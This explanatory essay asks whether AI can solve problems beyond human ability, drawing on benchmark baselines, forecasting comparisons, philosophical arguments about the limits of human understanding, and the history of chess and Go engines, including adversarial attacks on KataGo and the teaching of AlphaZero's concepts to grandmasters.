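# Whether AI can solve problems that humans cannot, and what a gradual transition looks like

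## What it means for a problem to be beyond humans

People have argued for decades about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will solve problems that humans cannot. By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that no mathematician had managed to prove, which answers part of the question. The rest is still disputed, in large part because people mean different things by "cannot".

Most of the systems in question are language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next and, after further training, can answer questions, write code and work through mathematics. A language model that can use tools and act over many steps is usually called an agent, though *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that the term "lacks a widely accepted definition". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a workable definition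 of an agent as an AI that makes plans to achieve goals, works through tasks whose outcome is uncertain along the way, and acts on its environment (for example, by creating files or delegating to other agents) with little or no human oversight.

In April 2026 one such agent, Anthropic's model Claude, shipped more than 800 software fixes and cut one class of errors a thousandfold. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the engineer overseeing the job estimated that it would have taken a person four years, and the company counts it as work that "simply wouldn't have happened otherwise". A competent engineer could presumably have written any one of the fixes, but the job was beyond humans in the sense that nobody had four years to spend on it.

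### Four senses of "cannot"

The repair job was *out of practical reach*, meaning that people could have done it, but only with more time, money and workers than they would ever have given it. This limit depends on budgets, so a company losing a fortune every day to the same errors would have found the engineers to fix them.

A problem is *unsolved so far* when no human has solved it, though one still might. Mathematics has the clearest examples, because mathematicians mostly agree on what counts as a solution and keep track of which problems are open. In January 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, announced a benchmark of such problems, which its *AI in math* describes as having "resisted serious attempts by professional mathematicians". An AI system that solves one of these problems has done so before any human, but humans might still have solved it eventually. A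 long record of failure is weak evidence that they would not have. Fermat's last theorem, for example, had gone unproved for three and a half centuries by 1990, and Andrew Wiles completed a proof within the next five years.

AI systems often deliver their mathematics as a *formal proof*, written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. An ordinary proof is an argument in prose and symbols that persuades trained readers, who fill in the small gaps themselves. A formal proof has no gaps, and the checker accepts or rejects it whether or not anyone can follow the whole proof. So people could have a proof and know that the theorem is true without anyone understanding why. Saying that humans "cannot solve" a problem may mean that they cannot find the answer or that they cannot understand it once it is found.

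A problem is *beyond human ability in principle* when no human or group could solve it however long they worked. Nobody has a confirmed example, and it is hard to see how anyone could confirm one, because failing to solve a problem doesn't show whether it is impossible for people or only very hard. Writers therefore rely on analogy. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* suggests that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, as Einstein did. A theory as far beyond Einstein as general relativity was beyond those physicists would belong in this class, if one exists.

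With pencil, paper and unlimited time, a person could carry out by hand every step of any computer program, including one that runs an AI. If that counts as solving a problem, nothing a computer can solve is beyond humans in principle. Most people will feel that someone who follows the steps for a billion years without understanding them has not really solved anything, but a definition that excludes this case has to say what solving requires besides producing the answer.

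Finally, some problems are *unsolvable by any machine*, because mathematics or physics rules out a solution for every solver, including AI. Alan Turing gave the classic example in 1936, when he showed that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a tester existed, someone could use it to write a contrary program. This program would take the text of any program, use the tester to predict what happens when that program runs on its own text, and do the opposite. It would loop forever if the tester's answer was "stops", and stop if the answer was "runs forever". When the contrary program runs on its own text, the tester is wrong whichever answer it gives. The argument applies to any tester, however sophisticated, so a better AI could not solve the general problem, although it may well settle many individual cases.

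Physics also limits which problems can be solved, often by limiting what data is available. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, argued that if a cosmic event is visible only once in a decade, a superintelligence has to wait for it just as humans do.

### Which humans?

People differ so much in their ability at any given kind of mental work that there is no "human level" to compare a machine with, as Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* points out. Any attempt to quantify a human level runs into this problem.

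Researchers usually compare AI systems on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. SWE-bench, for instance, tests a model on real bug reports from open-source projects and scores whether its fixes pass each project's own tests. Anthropic notes that models went from low single digits to nearly full marks on SWE-bench in two years. A benchmark with scores that high is saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes the best systems. Calling a score superhuman also requires a *human baseline*, the measured or estimated performance of people on the same tasks.

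Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports a human baseline for FrontierMath, a benchmark of 300 mathematics questions that range from upper-undergraduate level to ones that challenge winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. About forty exceptional students and subject experts met at MIT and formed eight teams of four or five. Each team had four and a half hours and internet access to work on 23 of the questions. The average team solved 19%, while OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, a strong model in 2025, solved 22%. But the best team solved 26%, and the eight teams together solved 35%, including every question the model solved.

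Whether the model outperformed humans depends on which human score is used for comparison. It beat the typical team, lost to the best one, and lost by more to all eight combined. The combined score is debatable because it gives people eight attempts at each question and the model only one. But the human scores may also understate what people can do, since no team had experts in all four advanced fields and people might have done much better with more time. Epoch AI also reweighted the results to match the difficulty of the full benchmark, which put the human baseline somewhere between 30% and 52%. It doubted this method because the same adjustment gave the model about 37%, when its actual score on the full benchmark was 19%. Later models have surpassed all these scores, but any similar contest would be ambiguous in the same way.

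Some researchers have tried to make such comparisons more transparent. *BetterBench* (2024), a checklist for benchmark designers, gives full marks only to a benchmark that reports human performance and explains how it was measured, including whether the people were average or expert. It has a "not applicable" entry for tasks that no human can complete. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers without a human baseline to explain why and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement. When a task is beyond people, there is no human score to beat, so the comparison rests on someone's opinion of what people could have done.

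Definitions of superhuman AI also differ in whom they compare AI with. *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, uses the smartest individual humans as the standard. Bostrom (1998) used roughly the same standard in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which defines a superintelligence as "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He explicitly excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The choice of comparison matters a lot in practice, because no single person can design every part of a smartphone, but companies do it every year.

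Whether a problem is beyond humans also depends on which tools they are allowed. Most people would credit an astronomer with a discovery that took a telescope. But if the tools include AI, a proof that an AI system finds at a mathematician's request is something humans can do, and hardly anything an AI could do for people would count as beyond them. In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI described superintelligence as AI that can outperform the smartest humans (reported in Goldman, 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*), even when those humans have AI to help them (reported in Tiwari, 2026, *Superintelligence AI can outperform smartest humans using AI*). The test is then whether a person working with an AI still adds anything to what the AI would do alone, which is a much higher bar than beating an unaided expert.

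### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's book distinguishes three ways in which a mind could outdo people, and they bear on the four senses of "cannot" rather differently.

A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, only much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces Bostrom's example of a copy of a human brain running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day of just under nine hours. Such a mind might never have a thought that a person could not have had, but it would quickly finish jobs that are out of practical reach for people, and it might settle open problems centuries before people would have.

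A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" (EA Forum, *Collective superintelligence*). Today's corporations fall short of that, but they illustrate how collectives do well on work that splits into parallel pieces and badly on work that does not. No number of people, for example, will ever write an operating system in one minute (AISafety.info). Even on a small job like finding a fact on the internet, someone thinking ten times as fast would take a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching side by side would finish only a bit sooner than one.

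In a comment on *Superintelligence 5*, Phil Goetz estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of between a thousand and ten thousand from 1800 to 2000. He blamed poor organisation, because scientists cannot read, or even notice, most of what other scientists produce. Others replied that earlier generations had taken the easy discoveries. One of them, who had worked on graphene, a single-atom-thick form of carbon, said that each experiment had to be far more complicated than the last. This is a forum argument over data that Goetz had not published there, so the figures deserve little weight. But the disagreement matters for how much a million AI researchers of human ability could add. If Goetz is right, they would have the same problem unless they organised themselves better than people do. If his critics are right, better organisation would help less, because the remaining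 problems are harder.

A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and, in the words of EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, "qualitatively much more intelligent". The usual comparison is with other animals, such as chimpanzees, which could not do algebra even with more time or in greater numbers. Quality superintelligence matters most for problems beyond human ability in principle, but it is also the vaguest of the three forms because nobody knows how to measure it. It is much less clear what "ten times better" would mean than "ten times faster" or "ten times as many".

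Bostrom argues that the three forms differ in direct reach, meaning the tasks each is good at, but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually build the others. For example, a fast enough mind of ordinary quality could design one of higher quality. People might do that too, and AI developers are trying to. Calling a problem beyond human ability in principle therefore has to mean that people could not solve it themselves, leaving aside anything they could build to solve it for them.

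### Putting time and people on a scale

In 2023 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed replacing the single threshold for human-level AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), with a range of thresholds. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* defines a system as a *t-AGI* if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time *t* to do the task. Ngo lets the AI take any amount of time, because he thinks a system that can do a task at all will nearly always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power to do it.

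A one-second AGI has to beat experts at tasks such as recognising objects in a picture or judging whether a sentence is grammatical. For a one-minute AGI the tasks include answering questions about a short text, and for a one-hour AGI they include sitting exams and giving legal opinions. A one-day AGI would review scientific papers better than most experts given a day, and a one-month AGI would found companies or make new scientific discoveries. Ngo thinks a one-year AGI would beat experts at basically everything, because longer projects can almost always be broken into parts. When he wrote, he judged existing systems to be one-second AGIs, close to becoming one-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from becoming one-hour AGIs.

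Ngo adds a second quantity to compare AI with groups of people rather than individuals. A *(t,n)-AGI* beats any group of *n* humans working together for time *t*. He usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, a system that outdoes all of humanity working together for a year.

For a single problem, one can ask which combinations of the same two numbers, time and people, would be enough to solve it. By the estimate above, one engineer could finish the repair job in four years, and 48 engineers might finish it in a month if the bugs could be split evenly among them. A problem is out of practical reach when some combination would be enough but costs more than anyone will pay, and beyond human ability in principle when no combination would be enough. If a problem is still unsolved, every combination people have tried has fallen short, which is compatible with either case.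 One can also ask how many people, working for how long, it would take to match AI at some kind of work, instead of asking whether AI has passed "humans" at it.

Commenters found several weak points in the scale. An expert's one second of thought may draw on years of earlier work. The physicist Edward Witten, for example, could give snap answers to questions in string theory that were far beyond any AI of 2023. Ngo replied that it is unfair to pick questions to suit what one expert has been studying, and that the months of study should count as part of the task. Another commenter pointed out that learning higher mathematics from scratch, or becoming a surgeon, takes people much longer than a year, so the scale may stop too early.

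The hardest objection to answer seems to be that tasks that take people the same amount of time can differ greatly in difficulty for machines. Summarising a 10,000-page book and inventing a new kind of laser sensor might each take a person a month, but the same critic who brought up Witten expected AI to manage the summary fairly soon and thought the invention would need new algorithmic breakthroughs. Ngo agreed that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at once, but he expected the gaps between them to be shorter than one would otherwise guess. That is a prediction about machines, and it can't be confirmed or refuted from the definition alone.

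## Arguments about whether human minds have a limit that machines could pass

People who disagree about whether any problem is beyond human ability in principle have had to rely mostly on argument. Some think humans can eventually understand anything that any mind could. Others think the human brain must have limits, as every other animal's does. A more recent argument is that trained people already do many practical tasks about as well as anything could. Its proponents still expect AI to keep improving.

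### People as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, believes that people are universal explainers, meaning that they can explain anything that can be explained. An AI might be faster than a person or have more memory, but it could never have an explanation that people were incapable of grasping. Deutsch made the case in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, which a forum post, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, quotes at length, and again in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*. It goes roughly like this:

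1. The brain is a universal computer, so with enough time and memory it could run any program that any other computer can run.
2. The only limits on the brain as hardware are therefore speed and memory.
3. People can extend both with technology, from pencil and paper to computers, until they match any other entity.
4. A mind needs nothing else in order to reach an explanation, apart from knowledge that it can acquire.

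If all this is right, people and AI can understand exactly the same things.

Deutsch applies the point about hardware even to specialised parts of the brain. If mathematical insight depended on a part that some people lack, that part would work by exchanging electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could do its job.

The last step is much harder to defend. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains just as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. Deutsch replies that if more speed and memory would not let people understand those parts, Rees is just claiming that the world is inexplicable, which Deutsch compares to believing in the supernatural. That doesn't seem to follow, because a theory could involve nothing supernatural and be clear to a mind with the right concepts,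 but not to a human one.

The universality of computation doesn't rule out a limit on human understanding, because a person can follow every step of a program without understanding it. A commenter on the forum post made this objection, and another replied that Deutsch never equated computing with understanding. That is probably a fair reading of Deutsch, but he then needs another reason to think human understanding has no limits.

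Patel objected that people differ too much for all of them to be universal. In an American literacy survey, more than a fifth of adults scored at the lowest level, where people struggle to add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch said that most of these adults could have invented the theory of quantum computing, given the right knowledge and enough desire to acquire it. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. Patel also pointed out that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores, which suggests that hardware matters. Deutsch answered that researchers may have missed some other cause, such as how adults treat children who look alike. That is possible, but if he can attribute any failure to missing knowledge or motivation, it is hard to see what evidence would count against his view.

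Other critics accept that people might be universal if they had unlimited time and memory, but point out that they have neither, so an explanation could be beyond them just because it is too long. Someone who read 250 words a minute, ten hours a day, for sixty years would get through about 3.3 billion words. No single person could read an explanation longer than that, although a fast enough machine could. A thousand people could divide it among themselves, but none of them would have followed the whole thing.

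Deutsch's defenders can reply that good explanations are short, as when Newton's laws replaced many separate facts about how planets move. But some arguments can't be shortened much. Suppose a computer could work out, from the length of any mathematical statement, a maximum length for its shortest proof, if it has one. The computer could then check every proof up to that length and find out whether the statement had a proof. This would let it tell whether any given program ever stops, which Turing showed to be impossible. So, for any fixed set of axioms rich enough to reason about programs, some fairly short statements have only enormously long proofs. Many of these proofs would be too long for any machine, but some are probably too long for a person and short enough for a machine.

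Deutsch would say that people can add more memory when they need it. One forum commenter agreed that, if engineers slowly merged better hardware with their brain, their future self might understand anything. But that future self might be unable to explain it to their present self, just as the commenter could not explain semiconductor physics to their kindergarten self. If a person with that much added hardware still counts as human, Deutsch may well be right, but we can then infer little from his conclusion about people alive today.

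### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks people have already reached a limit. In a 1989 paper he called a mind *cognitively closed* to something if the mind can't form the concepts needed to understand it. His main example is the question of how the brain produces consciousness. McGinn assumes that some natural property of the brain explains this, and argues that people have only two ways of finding it. Introspection shows them consciousness but not how it depends on the brain, and studying the brain through the senses shows them cells and signals in space but never consciousness. He doesn't think theory can identify the property either, because scientists introduce new concepts to explain what they observe, and they can explain everything they observe in a brain without mentioning consciousness. He concludes that the property exists and is ordinary, but that humans will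 never understand it.

McGinn's claim about theory is open to doubt. Physicists developed the concept of curved spacetime, which nobody can perceive, so people can form concepts that go well beyond what they see. McGinn would say that such concepts still extend what people observe in space, and that consciousness is different. It is hard to know who is right without the missing theory of consciousness.

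Many people who have never read McGinn believe in cognitive closure because of an analogy with animals. In Noam Chomsky's version, a rat could never learn a maze whose correct turns follow the prime numbers, however long it trained. Human brains evolved too, so presumably there are things that people can't learn either.

This makes some limit plausible, but it doesn't show where the limit is or whether it excludes anything people care about. Chimpanzees also lack a language in which to write down what they learn and pass it on, which may matter more than raw brainpower. People can at least state problems they can't solve, whereas a chimpanzee can't even ask a question about quantum theory. But being able to state a problem doesn't mean being able to solve it, and any list of known problems leaves out those nobody can think of.

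The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Michael Vlerick object that arguments for closure usually consider only the unaided brain. Scientists think with notation, instruments, computers and institutions that catch one another's mistakes, and they can keep combining these aids in new ways. Boudry and Vlerick also distinguish having an accurate theory from finding it intuitive. Nobody can picture seven-dimensional space, but mathematicians prove theorems about it. To show that a problem is closed to humans, McGinn would have to show that no combination of aids could ever help, and his argument about introspection and perception doesn't obviously do that.

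However, past success with such aids doesn't guarantee that they will always be enough. Even if McGinn is right about people, AI might not do better. A system that learned its concepts from human writing might have the same gap, although one that formed concepts another way might avoid it.

### Limits that bind every solver

Turing's halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop, is undecidable, so no AI can solve it in general. For other problems, a correct method exists but takes far too long, and a faster solver often helps surprisingly little. The travelling salesman problem, for example, asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, and Deutsch concedes that people could not solve many versions of it within the age of the universe.

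Suppose a lock has a row of on/off switches and can be opened only by trying every combination. Each extra switch doubles the work. A computer that tries a billion combinations a second could try every combination of 41 switches in an hour. In the same time, a computer a million times faster could handle only 61 switches, because a million is about 2²⁰, or twenty doublings. A lock with 100 switches has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations, which would take the faster computer 40 million years.

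This limit applies only when no method is faster than trying every combination, and a faster method often exists. Computers have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities by ruling out huge numbers of bad routes at once, and nobody has proved that a fast method for every case is impossible. So exponential growth is a serious obstacle for a mind that is only faster than a human one, but less of one for a mind that can also find better methods.

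In chaotic systems, such as the weather, tiny measurement errors keep growing. If an error doubles every hour, measuring a million times more precisely extends useful prediction by only twenty hours. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) quotes an argument by Lawrence that this limits intelligence. Past a certain point, he says, uncertainty dominates and more computing power doesn't help.

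The paper accepts that such limits exist but points out that people may be nowhere near them. It gives political forecasting as an example. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected long-term political forecasts from experts and found that they did no better than untrained newspaper readers, and in 2009 Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that the task was "simply impossible". Tetlock later ran a forecasting tournament with shorter-term questions. Its best participants, whom he called superforecasters, had error scores about a third lower than the other participants in the first year, and they outperformed intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. Kahneman and Klein may still be right about forecasts over decades, but the experts' failure had not shown how predictable politics was over a few months.

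### Whether trained people are already near the ceiling

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people are close to the best possible performance in many areas. Machines are so much better than people at chess, they say, because people calculate slowly, but few real tasks depend on that kind of speed. When one does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow tool for the fast part and keep control of the rest. In many other tasks, they argue, chance causes most of the remaining error, so even a much better mind could reduce it only slightly.

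They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They admitted that the predictions were not quite precise, because it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as a persuader's limited patience.

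The prediction about persuasion is hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that one well-known set of experiments measured whether people believed a claim or could be persuaded to give a £20 bonus to charity, which many would do willingly. An AI that succeeds at this might still fail to talk anyone into something dangerous. Forecasting is much easier to test because the outcomes eventually become known.

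Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares AI systems with its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten Pros answered 99 questions in early 2026, on subjects from elections to petrol prices. They had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using a separate set of questions, then combined the bots' forecasts into one team forecast and the Pros' into another. The bots' score on a question is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bot team and the Pro team gave to the actual outcome. Zero is a tie, and a score of −20 on a yes-or-no question means the bots gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the Pros did.

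In the second quarter of 2025, when Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay, the bots averaged −20.03, their worst result so far. In spring 2026 they averaged −1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest figure, from December, as −0.26, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. Pros still took the top four places in the individual rankings, but they held only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

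Other comparisons also put AI at about the level of the best people. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, and in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. One, built by Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms. But the superforecasters had last given forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to estimate statistically how they would compare with AI on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that AI systems had kept improving while the human baseline had not been updated. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the institute had also listed the baseline's age as a weakness and planned a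 new round for the autumn.

Another problem with the questions from prediction platforms is that forecasters see the current market price before answering. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether anyone had improved on that price. Of the forecasters with enough settled questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly did better after a correction for the number of tests. Copying the price would therefore have beaten most of them. The price may already be close to the best possible forecast, or the test may be too noisy to detect small improvements.

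In September 2026 AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and that the cup covers only four months. Nobody has yet been able to test good AI forecasters over several years. AI may also be weaker on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts interviewed for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November, thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these.

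*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion are "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". For forecasting, "falsified" seems premature. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people, and in the comparisons with Pros and superforecasters it has roughly drawn level. One would expect that result if both were near a ceiling, but also if AI were on its way to surpassing people.

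In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten discusses a study co-written by Daniel Reeves, who thinks AI may level off near the best humans. The study found that prediction markets improved on simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for film takings. But leagues deliberately keep sport unpredictable by giving teams similar resources, so sport may be a poor guide to how well people can forecast politics. Forecasting error is usually measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and what happened. On mostly geopolitical questions, Metaculus's Pros scored 0.13 points better than someone who always says 50%, while the markets on sport scored 0.04 points better.

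Alexander also gives rough scores on a scale where GPT-4 gets 0 and perfect foresight gets 100. Professional superforecasters get 35, and the best human team, under ideal conditions, gets 40 to 50. If these scores are roughly right, most professionals are below the ceiling, because the best team does better. Two of his guesses at where AI might stop are 56 and 65. He calls some of the reference scores napkin maths and gives about a 70% chance that AI will end up far ahead of the best humans. The case for more room for improvement seems somewhat stronger to me than the case for a ceiling, but a few more seasons of results should be better evidence than any of these estimates.

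### Which sense of "cannot" each argument concerns

Deutsch thinks no problem is beyond human ability in principle, while McGinn thinks explaining consciousness is. The reply about finite minds also concerns problems that are impossible for humans in principle, if people are limited to their current brains and lifespans. If people can extend both, many of these problems are out of reach only in practice.

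No machine can solve undecidable problems, or exponential searches and chaotic forecasts that require more time or precision than physics allows. Smaller searches and forecasts may only be impractical. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect claim that most of what trained forecasters still get wrong is also unsolvable by any machine.

None of these arguments has much bearing on problems that humans merely haven't solved yet. A machine might solve those first even if Deutsch is right.

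## How machines passed people in games, computer proofs and protein structure

Machines passed people in a few fields years ago. A *crossing* is the period in which machines in one field go from worse than most people to better than everyone. The crossing in chess is the best documented, because both people and programs have ratings.

### Chess

Chess ratings use the Elo system, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated *d* points below an opponent should average 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A player rated 400 points lower should score about 9% of the points. Beginners are rated around 800 and average players about 1500. The highest human rating on record is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, from 2014.

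AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that chess programs took 49 years to cross the range of human performance, from 1957 to 2006. A program probably played at a rating of about 800 in 1957. By 2006, a program called Rybka had reached 2902, above the best human rating, Garry Kasparov's 2851. AI Impacts could not trace the early ratings to their original sources, so the starting date may be off by several years, but the crossing clearly took decades.

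Kasparov played chess computers through most of the period in which they overtook people. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), he recalls playing 32 of them at once in 1985 and beating them all. He narrowly beat IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1996 and lost the rematch in 1997 by 3½ to 2½. He still tied matches against two of the best commercial programs in 2003, though the 1997 match is often remembered as the moment when machines passed people. For about ten years, whether the person or the machine did better varied from match to match.

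Programs kept improving after that. AI Factory's *The World Computer Chess Championship 2024* gives the top ones a rating of about 3645. By the Elo formula, Carlsen at his peak would score roughly one point in a hundred games against them. That estimate is approximate because programs earn their ratings mainly by playing one another.

### When a person and an engine beat an engine

For some years, a person using a chess program, or engine, was a stronger player than any person or program alone. In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament let people enter with any computer help they liked. According to Kasparov, Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong human player with a fairly weak laptop. Two amateurs, rather than grandmasters, won the tournament. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) names them as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen,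 rated 1685 and 1398, who used three computers. Kasparov credited their skill at directing the computers to look deeply into the right positions.

It is harder to say when people stopped adding anything. The best place to look is correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move. By 2016 the organisers of its world championship had stopped trying to police engines and allowed them (The Washington Times, 2016). Players were soon drawing so many games that *The Draw Problem in Advanced Chess* (2017), a critical blog post, predicted "draw death" for ordinary players as well. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) wrote that engines based on neural networks had since changed everything. In one game of a world championship final, he chose an opening partly because his opponent had handled it inaccurately before, which is information that an engine analysing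 only the board does not have.

All those draws make the human contribution hard to measure. Chess is probably a draw if both sides play perfectly, so once engines play nearly that well, a human partner's good ideas cannot improve the result, but overruling the engine with a bad one can still lose the game. Human help probably stopped adding much sometime in the 2010s, though no single match settled the question.

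### Go

The first Go program dates from 1968. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs could beat beginners by 1987 and that they passed the best players in 2017, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. Programs spent almost all of those more than thirty years at amateur levels. In 2013, one of the best still needed a four-stone head start to beat a professional. AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional on even terms when it defeated the European champion in October 2015. It beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 and Ke Jie in May 2017, nineteen months after that first win.

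So the length of a crossing depends a lot on which people it includes. Other crossings that AI Impacts (2020) studied also vary widely in length. Programs took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft, but only three to go from untrained to trained human level at labelling photographs in the ImageNet benchmark.

AlphaGo's best-known move was its 37th in the second game against Lee. The program used one neural network to suggest moves and another to estimate who was winning, and it searched ahead through the most promising lines. The first network, which had learned from human games, gave a person about a one in ten thousand chance of playing this move. Players had long thought that this kind of move, on the fifth line from the edge, gave away too much territory. AlphaGo's search favoured it anyway. Some commentators took it for a mistake,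 but AlphaGo won the game. Two games later, Lee found a move that AlphaGo had rated just as unlikely. The program replied badly and lost, its only loss of the match.

### Beating a superhuman program with bad Go

Later Go programs became much stronger than AlphaGo but could still be beaten by an opponent trained to exploit their weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary program by playing it repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power needed to train KataGo. The adversary learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capture it. It won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that was much stronger than any person. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the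 game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

The adversary was a terrible Go player that most amateurs could beat, so the results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors: KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary and the adversary beats KataGo. Ratings cannot represent this cycle because they give each player a single number, and the player with the higher number should win.

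Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, learned the trick from the adversary's games. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that Pelrine then won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play. Pelrine also beat one KataGo bot after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would let a professional beat practically anyone.

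More thinking time helped KataGo less than one might hope. With ten million search steps a move, which would take over an hour on good home hardware, it still lost 72% of its games to the adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added examples of the attack to its training. A newly trained adversary still won 56% of its games against a May 2024 version that searched deeply.
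- The researchers put a version of KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary learned to attack and KataGo learned to defend. Another new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computing power as the defended program, won 81% of its games when the program used a moderate amount of search.
- They trained a program with a different type of neural network, and it fell for the same kind of attack.

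A novice can learn to defend against these attacks from a short explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from self-play, because a program that practises only against itself always faces an opponent with the same blind spots. "Superhuman" at Go means better than people in the games people normally play, but a novice may still handle some other positions better.

In July 2026 the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo without this kind of trick, but with a two-stone head start worth about 18 points. He lost the first game and won the next two. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) notes that many experts would have called a single win a success, and that some analysts had thought people might need six stones. Shin told reporters that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" but that three stones would have given him the advantage, according to Son,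 in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. The gap looks smaller than people had assumed, though three games are not many and Shin wasn't confident that he could win consistently. The commentator Park Jung-sang thought that even three stones would have been hard without the ten years that professionals had spent training with AI, so human players have been improving too.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

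Players mostly learn from programs by asking which move is best and trying to work out why. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract knowledge more directly from AlphaZero, also a Google DeepMind program, which had learned chess entirely by playing against itself.

AlphaZero's neural network computes a long list of numbers, **z**, for each position when choosing a move. The researchers looked for a second list, **v**, which they called a concept, to represent a feature that AlphaZero's play favors. They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with a worse one and required **v**·**z**⁺ ≥ **v**·**z**⁻ at each step, where **z**⁺ comes from the chosen line and **z**⁻ from the worse one. Among the lists that met this condition, they took the one whose entries had the smallest sum of absolute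 values, which leaves most entries at zero.

Most of these concepts were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first used example positions to try to teach each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, which eliminated 97.6% of them. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games could describe those concepts as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games could.

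Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to learn 13 of the remaining concepts. Each grandmaster first worked through a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally worked through new puzzles on the same concepts. The first set usually had four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Nobody told the grandmasters what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

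| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
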